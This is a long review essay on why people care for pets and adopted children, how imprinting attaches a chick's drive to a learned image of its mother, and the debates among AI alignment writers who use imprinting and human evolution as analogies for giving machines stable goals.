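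Even if having a dog does lead people to have their first child sooner, this is weak evidence that people evolved to care for pets as practice for parenting. The practice would have to make them better parents or give them more surviving children over their lives, and nobody has shown either.

People do sometimes turn to pets after childlessness or loss. In *Why Do People Want Dogs?*, a British study, some participants had wanted a dog after learning that they could not have children, or after their children had left home. In Taiwan, people became more likely to get a dog after the death of a child, and even more so after the death of a spouse. A dog that replaces a spouse presumably provides company more than it receives parental care. In *Pet attachment and its impact on family planning in Singapore*, some owners said their pet made them more inclined to have children, some said less, and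 14 said it made no difference. The evidence so far suggests that pets more often precede children or make up for an absent child or spouse than prevent births, though cats may be an exception.

### By-product, bargain or manipulation?

If pet care is a by-product of parental care, people should respond to infantile features even in things that have never benefited them. They respond this way to Lorenz's jerboa and robin, which are wild animals, and to cars, which gain nothing from looking cute. Neither mutual benefit nor a history of selection on pets can explain those reactions.

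The by-product explanation does not account for why people keep dogs and not jerboas. Mutual benefit explains more of this choice. Dogs have guarded homes and helped hunters, and people who fed a useful dog may have left more descendants. Modern owners mostly get company. In the survey of dogs' roles, 97.6% of owners valued petting and physical contact and 93.7% valued unconditional love, while 37.5% got no benefit from the dog as a guard. Several of the Hungarian women said that their dogs looked after them too. *A Conceptual Framework for the Co-Construction of Human–Dog Dyadic Relationship* (Martin, Otis and colleagues, 2025) describes the bond as one that both partners shape. But we do not know whether keeping a dog for company has ever increased people's reproductive success.

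Selection has also acted on the dogs. Raising the inner eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and more like a child's, and one study found that shelter dogs that did this more often were adopted sooner. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues dissected dogs and wolves and found that the muscle that raises the inner eyebrow was well developed in the dogs but mostly absent in the wolves. People may have preferred dogs with this expression for thousands of years without knowing why. The samples were small, though, and the muscle might have spread for some other reason.

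This resembles the hawk-cuckoo's yellow wing patch, in that the animal receiving care has evolved a stronger version of a cue that carers already respond to. With dogs, however, people choose which animals reproduce, and their choices can harm the dogs. Flat-faced breeds have large eyes and short muzzles that strongly attract many buyers, but the same skull shape often makes it hard for the dogs to breathe.

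The three explanations answer different parts of the question. People probably respond to a puppy's face as a by-product of parental care, dogs joined human households partly because they were useful, and selection has made some dogs better at attracting care. Pet care is therefore partly a misfire, but a limited one, because most owners do not regard the dog as a child, and those with both usually put the child first. Adopting an unrelated baby is the clearer case of a misfire, because adoptive parents can feel nearly everything that parents feel for a biological child.

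## How can genes attach a drive to something the animal has yet to learn?

Genes can build detectors for simple features, such as the domed forehead that makes people want to look after a baby, or the moving thing with a head and neck that a new chick approaches. But within days a chick follows one particular hen, which it recognises from the side, from behind and in the shade. Its drive to follow is now attached to a memory it formed after hatching. Some AI researchers have tried to work out how genes could do this, because they face a similar problem with machines.

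### The access problem

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an AI that its designers want to value trees. Suppose they know it will learn a concept of a tree much like ours. They still cannot write a program that rewards it for the number of trees it believes there are, because before training they do not know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

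Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. The cortex, the outer part of the brain that holds much of what a person knows, probably starts with random connections. A concept such as death forms there during life, and where and how it is stored differs between people. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that makes a person afraid whenever they think about death. They can specify a circuit that responds to signals straight from the eye, because those signals arrive by the same route in everyone. On this view, people could have an inborn detector for cute faces but not one for thoughts about their families.

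Genes might be able to locate learned concepts if these form in predictable places, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind develop very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, who should then lack whatever feelings the circuit produces. Turner once put the chance that genes can locate such concepts at about 3%. He raised it to 30% in 2024 after researchers found a way to choose which part of an artificial network learns something, because genes might do something similar in a brain.

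In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, treats the same problem as part of a general account of the brain, which he divides into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain, and its output is useless until it learns. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. It can produce some behaviour by itself, and it also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and people may learn in similar ways, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards social status.

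This division would explain why the brain processes what the eyes see in two places. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is often a diving bird, and mice seem to have an inborn circuit that makes them run from it. A mouse's visual cortex may also learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which cells will do so is not fixed in advance, so genes cannot connect them to the running circuit. A separate visual area in the midbrain, called the superior colliculus in mammals and the optic tectum in birds, can detect the shape and trigger the escape instead.

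Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, points out that learning does not solve the problem by itself. A learning process could find the cells that represent the mother, but only with a signal that marks when it has the right answer, and genes would have to provide that signal without access to the concept. Byrnes admits that one could conclude instead that the brain does not learn from scratch. That would not help to explain imprinting, because a chick has to learn what its own mother looks like however much of its brain its genes wire in advance.

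### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, replied to Turner that evolution must have solved this problem many times. He calls his proposed solution *proxy matching*. In a chick, it would work like this:

1. Genes build a crude detector, the proxy, which responds to something like a large, moving thing that stays nearby.
2. The chick's brain learns to represent the things around it, such as its mother, its siblings and the nest.
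3. During an early sensitive period, the brain selects the learned representation that best matches the detector's activity.
4. That representation gradually takes over from the detector and controls what the chick follows.

The detector can be crude because it only has to pick out one of the representations that the chick has learned. Suppose, for illustration, that a chick takes 1,000 glimpses of its surroundings:

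| In view | Glimpses | Glimpses with detector active |
|---|---|---|
| Mother and siblings | 300 | 240 |
| Mother only | 200 | 160 |
| Siblings only | 300 | 45 |
| Neither | 200 | 10 |

The detector is active in 400 of the 500 glimpses that include the mother (80%) and in 55 of the 500 that do not (11%). It is active in 285 of the 600 glimpses that include siblings (47.5%) and in 170 of the 400 that do not (42.5%). Its activity therefore depends strongly on whether the mother is in view but hardly on whether siblings are. Once the chick's drive is attached to its representation of the mother, the chick can follow her even in the 20% of glimpses that include her but leave the detector inactive.

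The chick can become more accurate than its detector in this way only if the detector's mistakes are scattered across different objects. If a zoologist takes the mother's place, the chick becomes attached to the zoologist, and every number in the table can stay the same.

In a later discussion with Byrnes, Cannell doubted that a crude detector would be enough by itself. He compared relying on one to training an accurate cat detector on pictures labelled by a bad one, where a fifth of the pictures show cats. He suggested that the brain also uses its general knowledge of what things look like. The brain would learn to accept only what both sets off the detector and closely resembles things the animal met during the sensitive period. An animal that learned this way could later reject a stuffed toy that would have set off the detector, even if it had never seen a toy.

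Cannell regards the misfires of imprinting as evidence for his hypothesis. If a crude detector controls attachment at first, a hatchling should sometimes attach to a person or a glider, while an older bird should follow only its parent or a very good imitation. He thinks sexual attraction and the Westermarck effect may work similarly. The brain might estimate kinship from how much of its capacity it uses to represent a particular person, an amount that grows with familiarity. This does not fit the evidence on siblings very well. Among people who were present when their mother had a younger sibling, further years together made little difference to altruism or sexual aversion toward that sibling, although familiarity must have kept growing.

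Turner was not convinced that proxy matching reliably locates a learned concept. Cannell answered that it is "only reasonably reliable when the early training environment is sufficiently normal". They disagree little about goslings, because a gosling only needs a method that usually finds its mother beside a normal nest, and proxy matching could do that even if it fails elsewhere. Turner's harder cases are concepts with no simple sign that the senses can detect, such as death. For these, Cannell relies less on proxy matching. He thinks that simple detectors explain fears of heights and loud noises, but that a general fear of death comes from a drive to remain able to pursue one's goals.

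### A circuit for recognising the mother

Byrnes's sketch of imprinting resembles Cannell's but specifies more of the wiring. He adds a circuit called the MOMMY Thought Assessor to the Learning Subsystem. It takes in visual information and sends a score down a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem. The genome can specify the line in advance, because every gosling has the same one. The gosling then learns which sights should produce a high score.

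In the sketch, this learning happens between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The optic tectum applies a simple test for mother-like objects. When something passes, the tectum sends a training signal to the assessor, which changes its connections so that the same sight will produce a higher score. These changes stop permanently at 16 hours. From then on, the score depends on how well the gosling's view matches what it saw in those three hours. The Steering Subsystem uses the score to reward the gosling for being near the object, looking at it, and planning to get near it.

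Byrnes does not give a formula, but a standard learning rule shows how the first stage could work. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on measure the features in view, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the weights that the assessor gives them. The score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

and each training signal changes each weight by

*η*(1 − *s*)*x*ᵢ

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose the mother has two features, a long neck and grey plumage, each with the value 1, and that *η* is 0.25. Both weights start at zero, so the first signal raises each of them to 0.25 and the score to 0.5. The second signal raises the score to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. A grey bird with a short neck would then score about 0.44. When the window closes, *η* falls to zero and the weights stay as they are.

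The tectum's test can be loose because the mother is usually the only thing near the nest that passes it. The assessor learns from all the detail in the gosling's view, so it can become more exact than the tectum's test.

Byrnes describes the sketch as practice in thinking about such circuits. He finds it plausible but says he has not read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct. He meant it to describe geese, not human families.

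Byrnes and Cannell found they largely agreed, but Byrnes insisted that the detector and the learning circuit must be separate. The detector sets the standard of correctness, so nothing could correct it if its connections changed, whereas a learning circuit works best with many adjustable connections. In that discussion he treated both the closing of the window and the gradual takeover by the learned circuit as optional.

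### What if the learned picture changes?

A reader of Byrnes's sketch objected that three hours are too short to learn everything useful about a mother, including her smell and her calls. The reader also pointed out that the gosling's brain goes on learning after the window closes, so its representation of the mother may drift while the assessor keeps its old weights.

Suppose the assessor's final weights are 0.5 on each of its two features, so the mother scores 1. The gosling's visual system then reorganises. The mother now produces values of 0.4 and 0.2 on the old features, and 1 on a new feature with zero weight. Her score falls to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The gosling may now see her more clearly but have a weaker drive to follow her.

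Another reader replied that a mother goose hardly changes, so a gosling never needs to update its picture of her. But that does not answer the objection, because the gosling's own brain can still change.

Byrnes accepted that drift was possible, though he noted that brains seem less prone than artificial networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. He doubted there could be a direct remedy, because after the window closes no independent signal marks the right answer. The assessor could train itself by updating as if it were certain whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was looking at the mother. This might let it keep up with gradual changes, but Byrnes worried that it might also drift further off until it responded to patterns in noise. For instance, an assessor that was wrongly 96% confident that a neighbouring goose was the mother would learn from that goose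 and become more confident in its mistake. He also suggested that the circuit might stop mattering as the gosling grows up, and that a general liking for familiar geese might replace it.

The chick's learned picture changes, at least in the first day. Losing sleep soon after training weakens imprinting, and McCabe reviews recordings from single nerve cells in the IMM. When researchers disturbed chicks in the first six hours after training, cells that had responded to the object stopped responding, other cells started, and the responses were still unstable the next day. The responses were stable in chicks that slept undisturbed during those hours.

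The second memory store outside the IMM also takes time to develop. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* notes that it starts working four to six hours after training and can fully support recognition within 26 hours. An assessor that stopped learning before the second store was ready could not learn to use it.

A computer model by Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn offers some hope for self-training. McCabe reports that the model can update its memory of an object that changes gradually, even when some of the original features disappear. This works because the remaining features still activate the old memory, and connections from new features strengthen while it is active. But the model has no outside check either, so it should keep recognizing the object only if enough of the old features remain after each change.

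### How well do these accounts fit a real chick?

The 13-to-16-hour period in Byrnes's sketch includes the peak that Hess reported in ducklings, but it fits chicks badly. Their sensitive period usually lasts for days and varies a great deal, partly because it depends on what they have already learned.

The idea of a permanent freeze also fits the evidence poorly, since chicks can transfer their preference to a second object. McCabe describes brain recordings from chicks that were trained alone with an object and then lived with other chicks for nine hours. The IMM's response to the training object fell, mainly on the left side, while its response to an unfamiliar object rose on the right. The chicks' preference for the training object also weakened.

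Still, a chick that has switched to something else can return to its first preference, so part of the original learning must survive. Byrnes could keep the assessor but have it learn more slowly after the first few days instead of stopping. He could also let several learned objects compete to control which one the chick approaches, as Bateson proposed.

The evidence for an inborn detector is better. Chicks with no visual experience before a test prefer heads and the movement of living things, and chicks are still attracted to a fowl after lesions destroy the IMM. According to McCabe, the attraction to heads depends on the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Human newborns also favour face-like patterns, which Byrnes takes as a sign that the brainstem directs their attention to faces. The lesions show that the chick's detector can work without the IMM, but none of this evidence shows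 that it is in the optic tectum.

The detector is probably a collection of weak preferences rather than a single test. Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort proposed a model of this kind in 2026. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, combining several cues reduces false alarms. For example, suppose that each of three cues is present in 80% of encounters with a mother and 30% of encounters with anything else, independently of the other two. A chick that relied on one cue would accept 80% of mothers and 30% of other things. A chick that required at least two would accept about 90% of mothers and 22% of other things. Real cues are correlated, because anything with a head is also likely to walk, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

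The evidence gives less support to Cannell's claim that the learned representation replaces the detector. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (2024) reports that chicks exposed to one shade of red sometimes preferred another shade they had never seen. It attributes this to colour preferences the chicks had before they learned anything. Chicks have shown preferences for unfamiliar colours even after several days of exposure. The inborn preferences seem to keep working alongside the learned one, which is compatible with Byrnes's version, where the takeover is optional.

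Researchers have also looked for a link between imprinting and reward, the last stage of Byrnes's sketch. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory* describes scans of 17 newly hatched chicks that had imprinted on either red or blue. The network that seemed to store and retrieve the memory included the mesolimbic reward system, which helps to motivate behaviour. We would expect this from Byrnes's account, but activity in that system does not prove that reward makes a chick follow.

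The idea that the detector *trains* the learned circuit is the least tested part of both accounts. The detector might only bring the chick close to a hen, and the chick could then learn her appearance without any training signal, as in the two-process theory of imprinting.

Two findings favour this simpler idea. Chicks can become familiar with the walls of their pens, which would not trigger even a loosely tuned detector for mothers. And electrical pulses in the IMM made chicks approach a light that flashed at the same rate, though no mother-like object had produced the pulses. Both findings are hard to explain if chicks can learn only when the detector is triggered. The detector could still strengthen learning about some objects, which might help explain why an attachment to a hen is harder to change than one to a box.

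### Could learning close its own window?

Byrnes's assessor stops learning because something else switches it off. O'Reilly and Johnson (1994), in *Object Recognition and Sensitive Periods*, simulated a neural network in which learning itself ends the sensitive period.

As McCabe describes it, the network has three layers of simulated nerve cells, or units. The first represents a visual area of the chick's forebrain, and the other two represent parts of the IMM. Each layer excites the next, the third layer also excites the second, and units within each of the two IMM layers inhibit one another. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together, a rule known as Hebbian learning. Units stay active briefly after their input ends, which modellers call hysteresis.

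Hysteresis and Hebbian learning together let the network recognise an object wherever it appears. Suppose a hen on the left of the chick's view activates a certain unit in the third layer. As she walks to the right, she activates different input units while the third-layer unit is still active from a moment earlier, so the connections between them strengthen. After enough repetitions, the same third-layer unit responds to the hen on either side. The network links the two views without a label because one follows the other so closely in time.

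The same process makes it harder and harder to learn about another object. At first, no unit is strongly connected to any particular object. As training continues, the units that respond to the hen connect more strongly to her features and suppress their competitors more effectively. A second object that shares some of those features tends to activate the same units, which then inhibit the ones that might have learned to represent it. Learning past a certain level therefore ends the sensitive period without the need for a clock or hormone.

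The network also reproduces limited reversal. With enough exposure to a second object, its preference can shift, but it still recognises the first. McCabe lists eight predictions and reports that behavioural experiments have demonstrated seven. Biologists knew about some of these effects, including reversal, long before 1994, which makes the result less impressive.

The eighth prediction is stranger and would be a better test. When two objects alternate very quickly, the network tends to treat them as one, but less so when they are similar. With longer gaps between the objects, similarity makes the network more likely to treat them as one. At least one experiment did not find that rapid alternation made chicks treat two objects as one. McCabe suggests that conflicts like those in the simulation might explain this, but nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly.

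Learning alone cannot explain why the sensitive period ends, because the period also ends in chicks kept in the dark, and hormones can reopen it. Still, the network shows that a permanent outside switch is unnecessary.

Bateson and Horn's model suggests a more direct answer to the access problem. It has *analysis* modules that respond to features such as colour and shape, *recognition* modules that store combinations of features, and *executive* modules that control approach and withdrawal. Before training, every analysis module connects to every recognition module, and every recognition module connects to the executive modules. The activity of the recognition modules fluctuates at random. When a chick first sees a hen, the recognition module that is most active at that moment responds most strongly and suppresses the others. Its connections from the analysis modules that detect the hen's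 features then strengthen, as do its connections to the executive modules.

Genes could build such a network by connecting all the modules to the executive, without specifying which module will represent the mother. The chick's early experience would then determine which connection became strong. *Is imprinting such a special case?* (1990) describes this as a representation's "pre-emptive capturing" of the systems that control filial behaviour, and argues that it probably produces the sensitive period. The model also connects the analysis modules directly to the executive, so inborn preferences can influence approach without going through the memory, as the experiments on chicks without an IMM suggest they do.

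In the model, connections strengthen four times as fast as they weaken. Researchers estimated the real ratio by training chicks with one object, A, for two hours and then training some of them with another, B, for three more hours. The extra training reduced the chicks' preference for A over an object they had never seen, presumably because connections for A had weakened. It reduced their preference for A over B even more, since connections for B had also strengthened. Comparing the two reductions gave a ratio of 4.3 to 1. This is close to the model's ratio, but McCabe points out that the calculation assumes the chick's brain works like the model.

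### Imprinting without a parent detector

Neither O'Reilly and Johnson's network nor the IMM part of Bateson and Horn's model contains anything that picks out mothers. Researchers at Indiana University went further and argued that an animal might not need any inborn social preference.

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, built simulated chicks that learned from what they saw through a virtual camera. Each had two neural networks. One tried to predict how the view would change after each movement, and the other chose the movements. The agents received a reward for being wrong about what they would see next, minus a small cost for moving:

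reward = prediction error − cost of movement

This makes an agent curious, meaning it seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict. In an otherwise plain room, the least predictable thing is usually another animal.

Lee and colleagues first trained ten agents together and measured their grouping with an index that is about 1 when agents are scattered at random and falls towards 0 as they cluster. After training, the agents scored 0.22. In a more realistic world with grass and trees, agents raised together scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another.

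They then raised each agent alone with one object that moved at random. In later tests, the agents spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape. The agents had imprinted without any detector for heads, animals or mothers.

Curiosity produced a preference for the familiar object here only because the researchers switched off all learning before the tests. During training, the agents learned to approach the sight of the object because it kept surprising them. With learning off, they could not lose this habit, even if the object no longer surprised them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents that went on learning would keep looking for new surprises. They compare this freeze to the end of the sensitive period, but real chicks can prefer a familiar object while they are still learning about it. The freeze is therefore as much of a problem for this account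 as for Byrnes's.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, compared similar agents with real chicks. The chicks had spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Pak and colleagues copied the chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 agents in it, using three versions of curiosity. When the agents or chicks could choose between the familiar object and a blank screen, the results were:

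| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the object | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The last row comes from a harder test. The chicks and agents chose between the familiar object, shown mostly from new angles, and an unfamiliar object shown from the angle they were used to. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore looked more like the original picture, point by point. Most chicks still chose the object they had grown up with, but 21% of the agents consistently preferred the unfamiliar one because they had learned a particular view rather than the object.

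The agents had small, simple visual networks, so we can't infer from their scores what larger networks could do. Agents with one type of curiosity spent an average of 67% of their time near the object, while agents with another type spent 50%, no better than chance. The rocking object may also have been too predictable to hold a curious agent's interest for long, unlike the randomly moving object in the 2021 experiment. Chicks, however, readily imprint on objects that only rotate.

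Later work suggests that seeing was not the main difficulty. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks without labels on 10,000 images from each of four virtual chambers. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles about as well as chicks did. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained a more general type of network on 80,000 such images. It switched from grouping new objects by colour to grouping them by shape, but not when the researchers restricted the variety of views.

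However, these networks did not have to follow anything. To test recognition in the 2024 study, researchers used the right answers to train a separate program to identify which of two objects the network was responding to. The program's success shows that the network had a usable representation of the object. A chick must also connect its representation to the urge to approach, without being given the right answers. The difference between the 2023 and 2024 results may therefore be another example of the access problem, in which a learner has the right concept but its drive is attached to something else.

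The curiosity account has done better with fish. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) raised groups of blue or orange simulated fish and then froze their learning. Most spent nearly all their time with fish of the familiar colour. Real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time with fish of the familiar type. Simulated fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and reducing the strength of curiosity to a thousandth of normal weakened the preference. McGraw and colleagues conclude that evolution need not have produced a special mechanism for learning social behaviour.

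Their results support that conclusion as a claim about what is possible. Curiosity and a well-timed end to learning can produce social preferences in a tank where other fish are the most unpredictable things. But this solution depends even more on the surroundings than proxy matching does. A purely curious chick that hatched beside a calm hen and a flapping sheet of plastic might well attach to the plastic. Curiosity also does not explain why most chicks reared in the dark prefer a stuffed hen to one with its parts jumbled, when both are new to them.

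## By what standard is caring for the "wrong" child a failure?

Care for an unrelated adopted baby is a failure only by the standard of natural selection. But people who write about evolution and values disagree about what that standard is, and some of their disputes over whether evolution succeeded arise because they are measuring different things.

### Three standards

Care succeeds by the *gene standard* if it increases the carer's inclusive fitness, by the *family standard* if it goes to the carer's own young, and by the *welfare standard* if the young animal that receives it does well, whoever its parents are. When a gosling attaches to an adult, the attachment succeeds by the family standard if the gosling follows its own parent, and by the welfare standard if the adult it follows looks after it.

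| Case | Gene standard | Family standard | Welfare standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosling following a person | Usually fails, unless the person keeps it alive and it later breeds | Fails | Depends on the person |
| Reed warbler feeding a cuckoo | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Parent of an unrelated adopted child | Fails, though the loss may be small | Fails | Usually succeeds |
| Dog owner | Unclear | Fails, though owners with children usually put them first | Usually succeeds |

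All four fail by the family standard, but most do well by the welfare standard. Two people can agree about everything an adoptive mother does and still, by different standards, call her an evolutionary mistake or a success.

The gene and family standards can also conflict. The red squirrels that adopted orphaned relatives probably increased their inclusive fitness, even though the young were not their own. A parent who devotes years to their own child may lower their inclusive fitness if that child can never have children.

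The gene standard can also give different results for a single act and for the general rule behind it. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo loses that brood, so the table counts this as a failure. But if warblers that tried to reject cuckoo chicks would too often reject their own, the habit of accepting every chick meets the standard.

### Is anything wrong with a gosling that follows a fox?

Philosophers of medicine have had a similar argument about goslings. *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) retells Jerome Wakefield's example of a gosling that first opens its eyes just as a fox walks past, and imprints on the fox. Wakefield holds that the gosling's brain is healthy because it did what it evolved to do, and that failing to imprint on the fox would have been the sign of a brain disorder. But he thinks the gosling has a mental disorder, because the result is harmful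 and lasting, and the gosling would not follow its mother even if it never saw another fox.

Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, deny that anything in such a gosling is dysfunctional. They argue that a trait's function is only its most direct effect. The heart's function is to pump, even though pumping also circulates blood and so helps keep the animal alive. If keeping the animal alive were the heart's function, it would also be the function of the liver and lungs, and we could no longer say what each organ contributes. On this view, the imprinting mechanism's function is to store an image of the first large moving thing the gosling sees. In another of Wakefield's examples, that thing is a porcupine, and the mechanism still performs its function when it stores the porcupine's image.

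Fagerberg and Garson then look for another part that might be faulty. The stored image makes the gosling follow porcupines, as an image of a porcupine should. The heart also has a more distant function, circulating blood, which it performs by pumping. Making the gosling follow its mother is not a more distant function of the image in the same way, because the gosling does not follow its mother by following a porcupine.

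They also suspect that our judgement depends on what happens to the animal afterwards. A gosling that follows a porcupine will probably die young. If it had imprinted on a kind person who fed it and helped it live longer than usual, we might be less inclined to say something was wrong with it, although its brain would have worked in the same way.

Real hatchlings are choosier than these imaginary ones, but the argument also holds for a more accurate description of the cue. It shows that an attachment can misfire without any part of the animal being broken, but not that the attachment succeeded, since an animal that is working normally can still follow something that eats it.

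### Would people trade love for more copies of their genes?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), AI alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that people do not have genetic fitness as their goal. He takes this as a warning about AI, because it suggests that a process can shape a mind without giving it the goal that the process rewarded.

Soares imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same fitness functions better, such as leading the person to safe places with plenty of food. The offer includes a boost to the person's attractiveness, in case potential mates dislike people who don't enjoy art. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects his readers to feel the same. In a harsher version, the person dies, and something made from the same atoms spreads their genes as effectively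 as possible. A fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best possible offer.

Soares accepts that people care about having children and love the ones they have. But he thinks parents would still love their children even if the children exchanged their bodies for computers and no longer had genes. As a commenter in *Some humans are fitness maximizers* puts it, evolution may have produced parental care for reasons of fitness, but "that doesn't make them your reasons".

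Refusing to die is weak evidence that people don't maximise fitness, because we would expect natural selection to make animals afraid of death. Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting on Soares's essay, argued that a person can recognise the best action, be too frightened to take it, and still be maximising fitness within the limits of that fear. She also said she knows people who base all their major decisions on how many children they will have and how well those children will do.

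Rob Bensinger proposed a better test in reply. Suppose having many poor, unhappy children would produce more descendants than having a few happy ones. A parent who cared only about fitness would find this plan tempting and certainly not revolting. Tekofsky answered that parents might overestimate how much a good start in life increases their number of descendants. That mistake could explain why parents choose to have a few happy children, but not why the plan to have many unhappy ones would horrify them.

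Ben Pace pointed out that a woman could now have perhaps 50 to 100 children if other women carried embryos made from her eggs. He would expect people to have seized on this technology if they cared mainly about fitness. Tekofsky replied that society would probably punish anyone who tried this and their children. She may be right, but very few people seem to want to try it.

These tests support Soares's claim about most people, but they do not show that evolution tried to give people this goal and failed. Quintin Pope argued in the same discussion that our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Selection could change what people found rewarding and how they learned, but it could not favour brains that came to value a concept nobody had. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also says that natural selection never had this option. The missing concept is an extreme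 form of the access problem, since a gosling at least forms an image of its mother.

James Payor objected that early people surely had some idea of the number of their descendants or the power of their family. Pope agreed that they had ideas related to fitness, and said that people today are more likely to value those than fitness itself.

Alex Turner objected instead that the gene standard may be too imprecise to settle Soares's example of children without genes. Ancestors who left copies of their genes also left copies of other information about themselves, so the history of selection is consistent with either as the aim. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything and so cannot tell us which it meant. He does not think this makes his argument less worrying, because people would not care even if evolution could tell them.

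### What was selection favouring?

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths. Of their copies of a colour gene, 60% are the light variant and 40% are the dark one. The breeder breeds from all the moths that have two light copies, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. Each light copy leaves an average of 45 copies in the next generation, and each dark copy leaves 32.5. The light variant has the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness rather than at pale moths.

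By the same reasoning, selection favoured a desire to have children and a desire to protect them, and most people still have both. Sotala includes other people's children in the desire to protect. If he is right, adopting a stranger's baby may be an ordinary use of an evolved trait rather than a misfire.

A commenter replied that under a breeder, moths leave more young because the breeder chose their colour, whereas in the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Dark moths became more common when soot blackened English cities, and pale ones did when the air became cleaner. Each time, the favoured colour was the one that helped moths survive, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favoured better than any one colour does.

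This reply is convincing about moths, and it applies to care too. Selection favoured protecting other people's children only where doing so tended to increase the carer's inclusive fitness. But Sotala is right that the traits can last. He accepts that a behaviour may continue after it stops serving its original purpose, but rejects the stronger claim that behaviour in new conditions will become almost unrecognisable, because most people still want children and work hard to keep them alive.

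Jacob Cannell, who proposed proxy matching, applies the gene standard to the whole species and concludes that evolution succeeded. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that human intelligence has enormously increased what evolution rewards. If intelligent species often turned against it, he would expect to find, for example, the ruins of cities built by extinct relatives of elephants.

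The missing ruins are weak evidence, because they may only show that very few species become intelligent enough to build cities. Cannell's main point is stronger, but it does not contradict Soares, because billions of people can carry copies of human genes without many of them caring how many copies there are.

### A mother's love and a sterile child

*Thoughts about OOD alignment* uses something closer to the welfare standard. OOD stands for "out of distribution", which means conditions unlike those in which a learner was trained. The post points out that parents now have access to almost unlimited food, drugs and virtual reality, but do not try to feed their children to death, give them heroin or keep them in a beautiful simulation. A mother also keeps caring for her child after a bath or a change of clothes. The author suggests that evolution aligned mothers with their children, and that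 this alignment has survived a huge change in conditions.

One commenter objected that this judges evolution by human values. We admire a mother's love and think it should continue in new situations. But if a child lost its gonads at the age of two, selection would favour a mother who gave up on it and had another. The commenter added that aliens that ate babies might praise evolution just as warmly for making them so good at eating babies.

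The author replied that the claim was about mothers acting in their children's interests, not about their sharing evolution's aim. The commenter accepted this and admitted misreading the post.

Even by the gene standard, caring for a sterile child is not always a failure, because the child may help its siblings raise more children. Suppose, for illustration, that continuing to care for a sterile child means a mother has 0.4 fewer children later. Weighted by relatedness, she loses 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. If the sterile child grows up and helps its siblings raise an extra 0.5 children between them, she gains 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125, and selection favours ending care. If the siblings raise one extra child, she gains 0.25, and selection favours continuing it.

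For most of human history, a mother would seldom have known that a young child was sterile. Suppose that one child in 200 is sterile, and that mothers spot every case but also misjudge one fertile child in 100. Mothers who abandoned every child they judged sterile would abandon about two fertile children for every sterile one. The post makes a similar point, that an animal that cares for its babies no matter what is probably easier to evolve than one that has to judge something it may not understand.

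The example still supports the commenter's point. Parents who learn that their child is infertile do not usually love the child less, and few would think they should. Whatever selection favoured in the past, parents did not adopt the gene standard as their own goal.

The other side is broadly right that a mother's attachment holds up in new conditions, but parents do not care for their babies no matter what. Sotala quotes a study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, often immediately after birth. The timing suggests that many of these mothers had not yet become attached, so their decisions do not show that attachment breaks easily once formed.

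Culture may also explain part of the stability. One commenter on *Recreating the caring drive*, which makes a fuller case for studying maternal care as a model for AI, thinks the inborn part of parental care is fairly simple, such as disliking the sound of a crying baby and enjoying the smell of one's own. The commenter thinks people learn much of the rest from those around them. If so, part of the reason parents don't give their children heroin may be that they have learned what heroin does and what other people would think.

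Maternal love has a bigger problem as an example of successful steering. According to *Recreating the caring drive*, events around birth switch on a mother's care and direct it at a baby that is nearby and gives the right cues. That baby is nearly always hers, but the stability of her care does not depend on this. When researchers swapped newborn lambs and kids between sheep and goats, the foster mothers raised the young that the researchers had chosen for them. A lasting attachment is evidence that care can survive new conditions, but not that whatever produced the capacity to care also chose who receives it.

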